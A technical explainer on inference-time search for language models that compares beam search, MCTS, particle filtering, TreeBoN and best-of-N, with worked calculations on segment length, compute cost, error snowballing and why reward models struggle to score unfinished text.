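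The scorer in this version rates only finished responses, and the value of a prefix is the average score of the responses generated from it. MCTS can therefore use an ordinary reward model, which is designed to score complete text. It can also in principle recover from any bad choice, because it never removes a prefix from the tree, but the budget limits this in practice. Wei and colleagues report that systems for mathematics typically use 16 to 128 rollouts and trees 8 to 20 levels deep. A tree with three continuations per prefix and eight levels has 6,561 paths, so even 128 rollouts leave most of them untried.

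Many systems change one of the phases. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) evaluates partial solutions directly with a process reward model, a scorer trained to judge each step, so it can update values without waiting for a complete response. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) removes backpropagation to save computation and keeps the continuations that a trained value function rates highest, which is beam search over steps. Other systems keep backpropagation but don't average the values. According to Wei and colleagues, systems that write code often pass the maximum value up the tree, since one working program is enough, while systems that reason over retrieved documents often pass up the minimum, so that a chain of reasoning scores no higher than its weakest step.

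The same survey covers systems in which every node is a complete response and its children are rewritten versions of it. These systems are usually called MCTS too, but they search over complete responses rather than partial ones.

### Particle methods

Beam search treats the scores as exact. If one prefix scores slightly higher than another at the cut-off, the first survives and the second does not. Particle filtering, a method from statistics, leaves this partly to chance. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, apply it to language models as follows:

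1. Start $N$ responses, called particles.
2. Extend each by one segment.
3. Score each prefix and turn the score into a weight $w_i$.
4. Draw $N$ prefixes from the current set, with replacement, favouring those with high weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the responses are complete.

As in soft best-of-N, the chance $P(i)$ that any one draw picks prefix $i$ is proportional to $e^{w_i}$, so a prefix whose weight is 2 higher than another's gets on average 7.4 times as many copies. The program may draw a strong prefix several times and a weak one not at all. A prefix that is not drawn cannot return, as in beam search, but one that the scorer slightly underrates has some chance of surviving each round. Puri and colleagues argue that this makes the method less sensitive to scoring errors. If the program always copied the single highest-scoring prefix, it would be doing stepwise selection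 with $N$ candidates.

Random selection can still commit too early. If the scorer is overconfident about one opening, copies of it can replace most of the others within a few rounds. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that pretrained process reward models are overconfident in this way, and proposes a version designed to preserve variety among the particles and look ahead before resampling. A common measure of variety is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i P(i)^2$. With four particles, it is 4 if their chances are equal, but 1.06 if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each.

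The method in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it never resamples and produces $N$ independent, weighted responses. If the weights are exponentials of the scores, drawing one response with probability proportional to its weight amounts to soft best-of-N.

Puri and colleagues weight each prefix by its current score, so a prefix can benefit from the same good opening in every round. An algorithm from *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) instead uses the ratio of the current score to the previous one. A prefix that scores 0.8 in two successive rounds then gets a weight of 1 in the second, which gives it no further credit for its good start. The product of these ratios over a whole response is its final score.

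### How long should a segment be?

All of these methods require a segment length, and a simple argument favors a short one. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a monkey typing at random while a perfect checker inspects the text every $g$ characters. With a 26-letter alphabet, getting each block right takes $26^g$ attempts on average, which is 26 for one-letter blocks and about 12 million for five-letter blocks. However, the argument holds only if the checker is perfect and single letters can be judged.

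In practice, very small units are hard to score, because a token is often just "the" or part of a name, which can't be true or false. Scoring every candidate token also takes a lot of compute, unless each score takes almost none. Fixed-length chunks are easier to process, because all the candidates reach the end of a chunk together and the scorer compares texts of equal length, but a chunk may end in the middle of a claim.

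A sentence usually contains a complete claim, which makes it a natural unit for factual text. However, Min and colleagues found that a single sentence in a biography often mixes true and false facts. In mathematics, the usual unit is the reasoning step. Chen and colleagues and Cinquin and colleagues both end a step at a blank line, though a thought may not end there. Another method, CARDS, ends a segment where the model is very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that such points separate complete units of meaning.

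Chen and colleagues tested longer segments with a method called Variable-Granularity Search. It samples $B_2$ single-step continuations of each prefix and keeps the best $B_1$ prefixes overall. It then lets each survivor run for $g - 1$ more steps without scoring before it branches again. With $g = 1$ this is beam search, and they treat best-of-N as the other extreme, where $g$ is the length of the solution. For a solution of $L$ steps, the costs are roughly

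$$\text{steps generated} = B_1(g - 1 + B_2)\frac{L}{g}, \qquad \text{scorer calls} = B_1 B_2 \frac{L}{g}$$

For a 12-step solution with $B_1 = B_2 = 4$, this gives:

| Method | Steps generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 192 | 16 |
| Beam search, scoring every step | 192 | 192 |
| Scoring every third step | 96 | 64 |

The third method generates less text because only the survivors continue between branchings.

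On MATH-500, a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did best when the scorer checked every third step ($g = 3$), reaching about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. A weaker general model, Llama-3.2-3B, did best when the scorer checked every step. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model can write several correct steps in a row, so checking each one wastes computation. The scores support this explanation, as more than half changed by less than 1% of the score range over two steps. With a large budget, running a large scorer less often also worked better than running a small one more often.

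*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that finer checking is best above a certain budget, and that harder problems call for finer checking. Chen and colleagues, however, found that larger budgets tended to favour coarser checking, and so did the harder problems of the AIME competition. The disagreement probably comes from the theory's assumption that finer checking is more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that scoring an incomplete piece of reasoning can add noise. Their measurements cover only mathematics and a few models, but they cast doubt on the assumption.

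### TreeBoN, a worked case

Most of these experiments used mathematics. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tested a tree search on open-ended questions and instructions, and gave best-of-N the same amount of computation. TreeBoN is a wide beam search with fixed-length chunks. In the standard setting it has 128 candidates, four layers and four children per surviving prefix. With a maximum length of 384 tokens, it runs as follows:

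1. The base policy writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. A partial score ranks them. The best 32 survive and the program drops the other 96.
3. The base policy writes four different continuations of each survivor, again 96 tokens long, which makes 128 prefixes of 192 tokens.
4. The program prunes and branches in the same way twice more, until it has 128 complete responses.
5. An ordinary reward model scores the complete responses, and the best one becomes the answer.

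The base policy generates $128 \times 96 \times 4 = 49{,}152$ tokens, as many as for 128 separate responses of 384 tokens, but TreeBoN's final candidates are less varied. Best-of-128 chooses among responses with 128 independent openings, while at most 32 openings survive TreeBoN's first cut, and its final 128 responses may come from as few as two. With two layers and one child per survivor, TreeBoN becomes speculative rejection, which drops weak candidates early without replacing them.

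Qiu and colleagues found that reward models gave erratic scores to unfinished text, so they took the partial score from a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. After this training, the model assigns higher probability than before to the kind of text that won the comparisons. The partial score adds up these changes over the $K$ tokens of a prefix:

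$$r(y_{1:K}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{k}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base policy, which is also the starting model for DPO training. In theory, if the DPO model is ideally trained, the sum without the factor $1/k$ ranks the candidates by value, meaning the expected quality of the finished response. Each token's log ratio is then proportional to the change in the prefix's value when that token is added. These changes add up to the value of the whole prefix minus the value of the empty prefix, which is the same for every candidate.

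This argument doesn't hold with the factor $1/k$, because the tenth token then counts only a tenth as much as the first. Qiu and colleagues chose the factor because it worked best in their tests, but the evidence for it is weak. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, TreeBoN beat best-of-N 62.1% of the time with the factor and 61.5% without it, and each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points. Comparing the two models matters much more, since the win rate fell to about 22% when the score used only the DPO model's probabilities.

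In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. Openings that say unicorns are mythical scored high in the first layer, and the search extended them. One that called unicorns mythological but "easily caught" scored low, and the program dropped it. This is the kind of early correction that could make answers more truthful, but the main tests measured general preference. GPT-4 compared the answers from TreeBoN and best-of-128 to 100 prompts from each of four datasets, in three runs. The base policy had 8 billion parameters, and two different DPO models supplied the partial scores. Averaged over the four datasets, TreeBoN's win rates were:

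| DPO model | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR | 63% | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| Iterative-DPO-final | 62% | 57% | 53% | 50% |

The lead shrinks as responses get longer, and with the second DPO model it disappears at 768 tokens. The number of layers stayed at four, so longer responses also meant longer segments and later pruning. These changes may explain part of the decline, but the experiments do not separate their effects from that of response length itself.

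A further comparison helps show how much of the gain came from the tree and how much from the new score. All these win rates are against ordinary best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, with the second DPO model where a method needs one:

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with the reward model also scoring prefixes | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| No tree, unweighted DPO score | 64.9% | 51.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |
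| No tree, weighted DPO score | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| TreeBoN | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

The tree adds almost nothing when the reward model scores the prefixes. At 192 tokens, best-of-128 with the unweighted DPO score did as well as TreeBoN, so the better scorer could account for the whole gain at that length. TreeBoN clearly beat every version without a tree only at 384 tokens. With the SFR model, it beat the weighted version without a tree at all four lengths, by 2 to 6 points. The tree thus seems to help somewhat if the partial score is good, but less than the headline win rates suggest. The DPO models were also trained on preferences from the same reward model used to select the final response. This probably helped the two scorers agree, and a DPO model trained on other preferences might match the reward model less well.

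With only 8 candidates and about 6% of the computation, TreeBoN also beat best-of-128 in 54.5% of comparisons. But best-of-128 was not much harder to beat than best-of-8, which TreeBoN beat in 56.4% of comparisons, apparently because GPT-4 rated their responses about equally here.

Qiu and colleagues also tried scoring with a process reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 192 tokens, too few for many solutions, TreeBoN solved 51% of the problems and best-of-128 solved 44%. With 384 tokens, TreeBoN solved 96% and best-of-128 solved 97%. Pruning may have helped under the tighter limit by favouring responses that reached the answer quickly.

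### What the search costs

TreeBoN generates exactly as many tokens as best-of-N, and particle filtering about as many if the program reuses the computation for shared prefixes. Other searches usually generate more. Cinquin and colleagues counted the tokens that a 7-billion-parameter model generated on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Tokens generated (millions) | Compared with best-of-8 |
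|---|---|---|
| Stepwise selection, 6 candidates | 56 | 0.7 times |
| Best-of-8 | 82 | 1 |
| Stepwise selection, 20 candidates | 187 | 2.3 times |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 6 continuations each | 202–210 | 2.5 times |
| Greedy best-first search | 652–680 | 8 times |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 894 | 11 times |

These figures are for particular settings, and a smaller search would use less compute. MCTS uses so much largely because, as *Inference Scaling Laws* points out, much of the text it generates is used only to estimate how good a prefix is and never becomes part of the answer. Comparing the accuracy of best-of-8 with that of an MCTS that uses 11 times as many tokens therefore gives MCTS an advantage.

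Scoring adds to the time spent generating tokens. The scorer doesn't write anything, so it can read a whole prefix in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the same text, but its share of the running time is still considerable. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, timed a beam search in which the base policy and the process reward model each had 7 billion parameters. Generation took 2.3 times as long as scoring, so scoring took a little over a quarter of the running time.

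Memory can be the tighter limit. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefixes with the same beginning can share that part of the cache, but each branch needs its own space once they diverge. Jeong and colleagues found that memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidates in the beam. *ArborKV* (2026) notes that branching and backtracking greatly enlarge the cache. A search that may return to an old prefix has to keep that prefix's cache or recompute it. The scorer normally needs its own cache, but in *KV-PRM* (2026) it reads the base policy's cache instead of the text, which cuts the extra memory per sequence by a factor of up to 34.

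Pruning also causes delays on parallel hardware. In best-of-N, a graphics processor can work on all the responses at once because none depends on another until the final choice. Beam search has to score all the prefixes before choosing which to keep, so candidates with short segments wait for the one with the longest. Jeong and colleagues measured this delay for a 3-billion-parameter model with 4 or 8 candidates. The median share of running time spent waiting was between 20% and 55%, and was higher on harder problems. Fixed-length chunks should avoid most of this delay. In MCTS, each iteration depends on the scores from the previous one, so the iterations have to run largely one after another.

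One remedy is to start extending a promising prefix before all the scores are in, and discard the work if the search drops that prefix. The system by Zhong and colleagues combines this with a rule for stopping early. Together, they made MCTS methods 1.8 to 3 times faster and beam-like methods 1.2 to 1.9 times faster, with about the same accuracy. The gains were largest when the hardware had few requests and would otherwise have been idle.

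Jeong and colleagues found that simple guessing led to two to three times as many scorer calls, and that it was slower than ordinary beam search when a server handled more than 8 requests at once. Their system drops a candidate as soon as enough others have outscored it, computes identical beginnings only once, and groups scoring jobs into large batches. With 8 candidates on the MATH problems, it produced 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens per second as ordinary beam search. With 32 candidates, it cut the average time per token from about 330 to 195 milliseconds and used 22% less memory for the cache.

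## When should choosing early beat choosing at the end?

Even when true sentences are common, a long response with no false sentences is rare. Selecting among partial responses to collect true sentences one at a time should therefore be easier than sampling complete responses until one is entirely true. This argument holds up fairly well when the scorer makes mistakes, but much less well when all the candidates make the same mistake.

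### A calculation with five sentences

Suppose a response has five sentences, each true with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. A single response is then wholly true with probability $0.7^5 = 0.17$. With a perfect scorer, best-of-8 succeeds whenever at least one of its responses is wholly true:

$$1 - (1 - 0.7^5)^8 = 0.77$$

Stepwise selection can spend the same 40 sentences on 8 candidates for each of the five positions. With a perfect scorer, it fails at a position only if all 8 candidates are false, so it succeeds with probability

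$$(1 - 0.3^8)^5 = 0.9997$$

The difference grows with length. For 20 sentences, the same formulas give 0.006 for choosing at the end and 0.999 for choosing early. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains such gaps with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any output. The sampling effort grows with this coefficient. In the example, it is $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ for one sentence and $1/0.7^{20}$, or about 1,250, for 20.

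If the sentence scorer makes mistakes and picks a true sentence in only 90% of rounds, all five choices are right with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, which is worse than the 0.77 of best-of-8. Stepwise selection needs five right choices in a row, so the scorer has to be right about 95% of the time to match best-of-8.

This comparison still gives best-of-8 a perfect scorer. It is fairer if both methods use the same imperfect scorer, which accepts or rejects each sentence separately. Stepwise selection takes a random accepted candidate in each round, and best-of-8 returns the response with the most accepted sentences, breaking ties at random. Each method then uses 40 equally reliable judgements.

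| True sentences accepted | False sentences accepted | Right choices per round | Stepwise: all five true | Best-of-8: all five true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 77% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 79% | 58% |
| 80% | 20% | 90% | 60% | 43% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% | 43% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 17% | 17% |

The third row returns to the case where 90% of choices are right. Stepwise selection does no better than before, but best-of-8 drops from 77% to 43%. Few of its candidates are entirely true, and they compete with many that contain one or two false sentences the scorer wrongly accepted. Unfinished text may be harder to score, so stepwise selection may have to use a worse scorer. With the third-row scorer, it still does slightly better than best-of-8 with the second-row scorer, which makes half as many mistakes. With the fourth-row scorer, though, it does much worse than best-of-8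 with the second-row scorer.

The assumption that every sentence is equally risky is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest, and that models often correct themselves later in the text. Suppose three of the five sentences are certain to be true and the other two each have a 41% chance of being true. A single response is still wholly true 17% of the time, but only two choices now matter. If each choice is right 90% of the time, stepwise selection succeeds 81% of the time instead of 59%, more often than even best-of-8 with a perfect scorer.

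### Errors that all the candidates share

The calculation gives each new candidate a fresh chance of being true, which is unrealistic when the model lacks the relevant fact. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the large open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked about a date and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts at the same question, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

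Suppose the model lacks the fact at one position in ten, so that every candidate there is false, and that candidates elsewhere are true with probability 0.78. On average, 70% of sentences are still true, and a single response is still wholly true 17% of the time. But with perfect scorers, stepwise selection now succeeds with probability 0.59 and best-of-8 with 0.55, so the lead shrinks from 23 points to 4. No method can select a true sentence that the model never writes, although the scorer could give a higher score to a candidate that leaves the point out, which would make the response less informative.

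### How far stepwise selection moves from the base policy

Stepwise selection also changes the distribution of responses more than best-of-N does with the same number of candidates. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its segments, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is a sum with one term per segment. On average, each term is at most the best-of-N bound, which is 1.2 nats for 8 candidates. For five choices, this gives

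$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le 5\left(\log 8 - \frac{7}{8}\right) = 6.0 \text{ nats}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove the general version, in which the multiplier is the expected number of segments. To reach a bound of 6.0 nats, best-of-N would need about 1,100 responses, or 5,500 sentences, while stepwise selection needs 40 sentences.

Writing only true sentences requires a smaller change. A policy that does this, and otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions, is $\log(1/0.168) = 1.8$ nats from the base policy. If stepwise selection moves much further than this, the rest of the change comes from other properties that the scorer rewards. Some of these may be harmless, such as short sentences, but the scorer may reward others by mistake.

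Suppose a tenth of the base policy's sentences are false in a way that earns them the highest scores. An ordinary five-sentence response contains 0.5 of them on average. If best-of-8 returns the response with the most such sentences, the average rises to 1.5, and stepwise selection with eight candidates per sentence raises it to 2.8. For rare exploits, the risk depends on their probability and the number of draws, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out for best-of-N. If only one sentence in a thousand is an exploit, both methods return one about 4% of the time, because both sample 40 sentences. The extra danger of stepwise selection therefore comes mainly from scorer errors common enough to recur within one response.

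Using fewer candidates per round reduces the distance. If the scorer is perfect, choosing each sentence from 3 candidates gives a wholly true response with probability 0.87, and the distance is at most 2.2 nats. Best-of-23 has about the same bound and succeeds with probability 0.985, but it generates 115 sentences instead of 15. In this example, stepwise selection saves computation but changes the policy more for the same success rate.

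Experiments show similar savings. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) found that selecting block by block reached similar rewards with far fewer candidates, and Beirami and colleagues estimated a saving of about tenfold for similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. But with many short blocks, the bound on divergence can become very large. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with blocks of 16 tokens, going from 2 to 16 candidates per block raised the bound from 2.9 to 27.7 nats and the worst-case reward from 0.68 to 1.27. Best-of-N would need about 3 trillion responses to reach a bound of 27.7 nats. The true divergence may be much smaller, but a bound this large gives no assurance that the responses resemble the base policy's.

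### Do early errors cause later ones?

The five-sentence calculation treats sentences as independent, so it does not rely on the common argument for early selection that one false sentence leads to more. Very strong dependence would actually help best-of-N. If the first sentence is true with probability 0.7 and the other four are true exactly when it is, a single response is wholly true 70% of the time, and 8 responses almost always include one that is. Early selection would then mainly save computation, because a program could choose the best of 8 openings and write only four more sentences, 12 in all instead of 40.

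The best-known evidence for the premise comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, chosen because a model probably could not work out the answer before its first word. GPT-4 still began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and only 17% of its answers were right. It then defended the wrong answers with false claims, such as that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked about such claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false, and ChatGPT 67%.

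These claims followed from the wrong opening, so a better opening would have prevented them. But error rates stayed about as high at higher temperatures, which suggests that several sampled openings would often share the wrong answer. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the errors much more than raising the temperature did. Zhang and colleagues suggested beam search as a remedy but could not test it because OpenAI's interface did not support it.

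*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found a similar effect in a task that requires no knowledge. Models had to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and the experimenters replaced some of the models' earlier totals with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters also showed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not, even when every earlier total was wrong. For such models, the snowballing argument for choosing early may be much weaker.

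Ordinary factual text gives a different picture. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies and found that the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test whether early errors were responsible, they changed details in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. This lowered the accuracy of the first sentence from 97% to 83%, but the accuracy of the rest hardly changed:

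| | First sentence | Second sentence | All later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

Errors in neighbouring facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors in facts further apart had no significant correlation. A longer preceding text made no real difference either. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is fact exhaustion, in which the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details. In support, they found that writing 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life, rather than 400 words on one part, raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

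The altered-opening test is limited because it used one model and because few later sentences in a biography depend on a date of birth. A wrong profession in the opening might do more damage.

More recent evidence suggests that errors do cluster. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long answers from several families of open models against web searches. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, claims were unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about half the time after an unsupported one. The ratio of the second rate to the first rose from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for this one. Some of this clustering may occur because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure topic. When Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities after a first error, later unsupported claims fell by 35 to 74%. Better choices can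 therefore prevent some later errors, at least when a stronger model guides those choices.

Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples disagree in meaning. It was 28 to 34% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error in a run, so it was a weaker signal of follow-on errors. A scorer based on agreement may therefore work best before the first false claim enters the prefix.

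These results are compatible if the strength of snowballing depends on the task. An early error does the most harm when later text depends on it, as in a justification or a calculation. In a biography, many sentences are nearly independent, and the most error-prone ones come late. Selection should then focus on the later sentences or on deciding when to stop, but the candidates are also most likely to all be wrong late in the text.

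### Choices that come too early

After four rounds of stepwise selection, the last 8 candidates share their first four sentences. If those sentences neglect half of the question, none of the 8 can be a balanced answer. Best-of-8 still chooses among 8 different responses. This loss of variety under stepwise selection matters most when a fault in the early sentences becomes visible only later.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each prefix gets the score its parent should have had. All the candidates in a round then have the same score, so a randomised form of stepwise selection does no better than the base policy. But each score still shows whether the previous choice was good, so a program that can go back could use it. Their algorithm, VGB, sometimes deletes the last segment instead of adding one, with probabilities that depend on the base policy and the scores. If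 the scores of complete responses were exact, VGB would in the long run return these responses in the right proportions, even with imperfect intermediate scores. In tests on bracket sequences and code, VGB did better than simpler methods on several measures.

A search may need to go back several tokens to recover from a mistake. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) collected prefixes after which a trained model had made a mistake. Sampling again from these prefixes succeeded 33% of the time. Deleting the last token first raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%. The model had apparently gone wrong before the token where the mistake became visible.

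Small scoring errors can also add up. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a certain letter by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Over $H$ choices, the distribution of responses drifts from the intended one by an amount that grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, until the two no longer overlap. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they still overlap by about 80% after 400 choices and become almost entirely different only after tens of thousands. All the responses still meet the stated requirement, but they appear in the wrong proportions.

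*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves a more general limit that depends on the Bellman error $\varepsilon$, a measure of how badly a prefix's score disagrees with the scores of its extensions. In the worst case, any method that samples tokens and scores prefixes needs time that grows at least like $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ to come close to the intended distribution over responses of $T$ tokens. For 100 tokens, this factor is about 2 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 575 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Choosing early therefore keeps its exponential advantage only if the scores are very consistent from step to step.

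### What beam search can guarantee

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which beam search is likely to keep the right response. The search ranks prefixes by the base policy's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the complete responses. It has no direct access to the probabilities, so it estimates them by sampling $N$ next tokens from each prefix.

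In this setting, even if the right token has probability $1/C$ at every position, ordinary beam search in some cases loses the right response at least half the time unless $N$, the number of samples per prefix, exceeds $C^2/16$. That threshold is 625 when the token's probability is 1%. The search fails when rare wrong tokens get sampled, receive too high an estimate and push the right prefix out of the beam. He et al. therefore discard tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold, which makes the necessary $N$ roughly proportional to $C$. The total number of samples then grows polynomially with the length of the response, while the known guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many. In their simulations, best-of-N lost accuracy quickly as responses grew longer, while beam search lost much less.

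The guarantee depends on a strong assumption. If $a^*$ is the right response, then for every length $t$ and every other prefix $a$ of that length,

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a^*_i \mid x, a^*_{<i})}{\pi(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})} \ge \kappa > 0$$

The assumption requires the right beginning to always be the most probable one, by a margin. If a program could read the probabilities, greedy decoding would find the right response without any search. He and colleagues construct a case where the assumption fails and beam search with a width of one loses the right response at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

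The choice among complete responses can also fail. The bound on the expected loss includes the term $2\sqrt{\bar{C}\,\epsilon^2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's typical error and $\bar{C}$ is one divided by the probability of the whole right response. For 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.71. He and colleagues prove that the loss is of this order in some cases. The polynomial growth therefore applies only to keeping the right response in the beam.

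The main assumption is likely to fail for questions about common misconceptions, because the most probable beginning may be a falsehood that people often repeat. Ranking prefixes by probability would then favour the false answer, so the search would need a scorer that uses better information than the base policy's probabilities.

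## Why is unfinished text hard to score?

The five-sentence calculation assumed a scorer that accepts or rejects each sentence as soon as the model writes it. But unfinished text may not yet be good or bad, true or false. It is also unclear what the score of a prefix should measure.

### Quality so far and expected quality

A prefix score may stand for how good the text is so far, or for the prefix's value, meaning how good the finished response is likely to be. If $r$ scores complete responses, the value is the average of $r$ over the ways in which the base policy $\pi$ might continue:

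$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\ge t} \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x, y)\,\right]$$

Suppose someone asks whether Vikings wore horned helmets, which they did not. A finished answer scores 9 if it rejects the myth and 1 if it repeats it. (The openings and all the numbers are invented.)

| Opening | Quality so far | Continuations that reject the myth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Vikings were seafarers from Scandinavia. | 9 | 30% | 3.4 |
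| Many films show Vikings with horns on their helmets, but | 4 | 95% | 8.6 |

The opening about seafarers is true and well formed, but the model often goes on to mistakenly describe horned helmets. The opening about films is only a fragment, yet it nearly always leads to the right answer. A scorer that rates only the text so far therefore gives a higher score to the opening about seafarers, while a value function favors the one about films because it predicts the quality of the finished response.

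A search should usually choose prefixes by their value. False statements in a prefix lower its value too, because they stay in the finished response. Value also depends on the model and on what the program does next. A better-informed model might always complete the seafarers opening correctly. The formula assumes that the model finishes the response without further selection, but a search will select again. If the program samples 8 continuations of the seafarers opening and reliably identifies a correct one, it succeeds 94% of the time instead of 30%, so the choice of opening hardly matters.

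A reward model trained on complete responses may not measure either quantity. At best, it estimates how good the text would be as an entire answer. The more promising opening ends with the word "but", which would make it a terrible complete answer, so the reward model could reasonably give it a very low score.

### What a reward model learns from complete responses

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turned a difference between two WebGPT scores into the odds of winning a comparison. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

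$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}\right]$$

A pair of responses with equal scores adds 0.69 to the training loss, while a pair in which the preferred response scores 2 points higher adds only 0.13. In most preference datasets, both responses in a pair are complete, because people find fragments hard to judge.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give prefixes arbitrary scores. They write the score of a text as the sum of contributions from its tokens, so the score of a prefix is the sum up to that point. The training data determine only the totals for complete responses, and many sets of contributions add up to the same total.

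An invented example with three-sentence responses shows what can go wrong. Each cell gives the scores after the first, second and final sentences.

| Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C | −2, 0, 3 | 4, 2, 1 |

All three models give the preferred response an 88% chance of winning, so they have the same loss and would do equally well in best-of-N. A search guided by model A keeps the better response, while one guided by model C drops it after one sentence. Model B, Rashid and colleagues' example, gives every prefix a score of zero until the last token. Using it to adjust token probabilities would therefore leave the base policy unchanged up to the last token.

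The theorem does not show that real reward models behave like B or C. A network uses the same parameters for all texts, so a prefix that resembles a good complete answer will probably get a good score. To see what happens in practice, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries and cut three quarters of them short. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising, and the researchers compared their choices with the reward model's.

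| Share of the summary shown | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

Agreement on unfinished summaries was no better than guessing. But each length had only about ten pairs, and fewer after the researchers removed ties, so each figure could easily be off by 15 points or more. The people comparing the summaries may also have guessed wrong about which one would turn out better.

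Other results in the same paper suggest that the scores contain some information. The ARGS method scores every candidate token with a reward model trained on complete responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, although part of the gain may come from always picking the top token, whereas the baseline sampled at random. On the general instructions of UltraFeedback, the average reward rose only from −0.18 to 0.01, with standard errors of 0.12, while best-of-10 reached 1.15.

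### Do partial scores predict final ones?

Speculative rejection, a faster version of best-of-N, depends on partial scores being informative. The method, described in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), starts far more responses than one graphics processor has the memory to finish, for example 5,000. When memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores what each response contains so far, and the program stops a fixed fraction of the responses, those with the lowest scores. The others continue until memory fills again, and the process repeats. The highest-scoring finished response becomes the answer. On AlpacaFarm, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward that speculative rejection reached with one.

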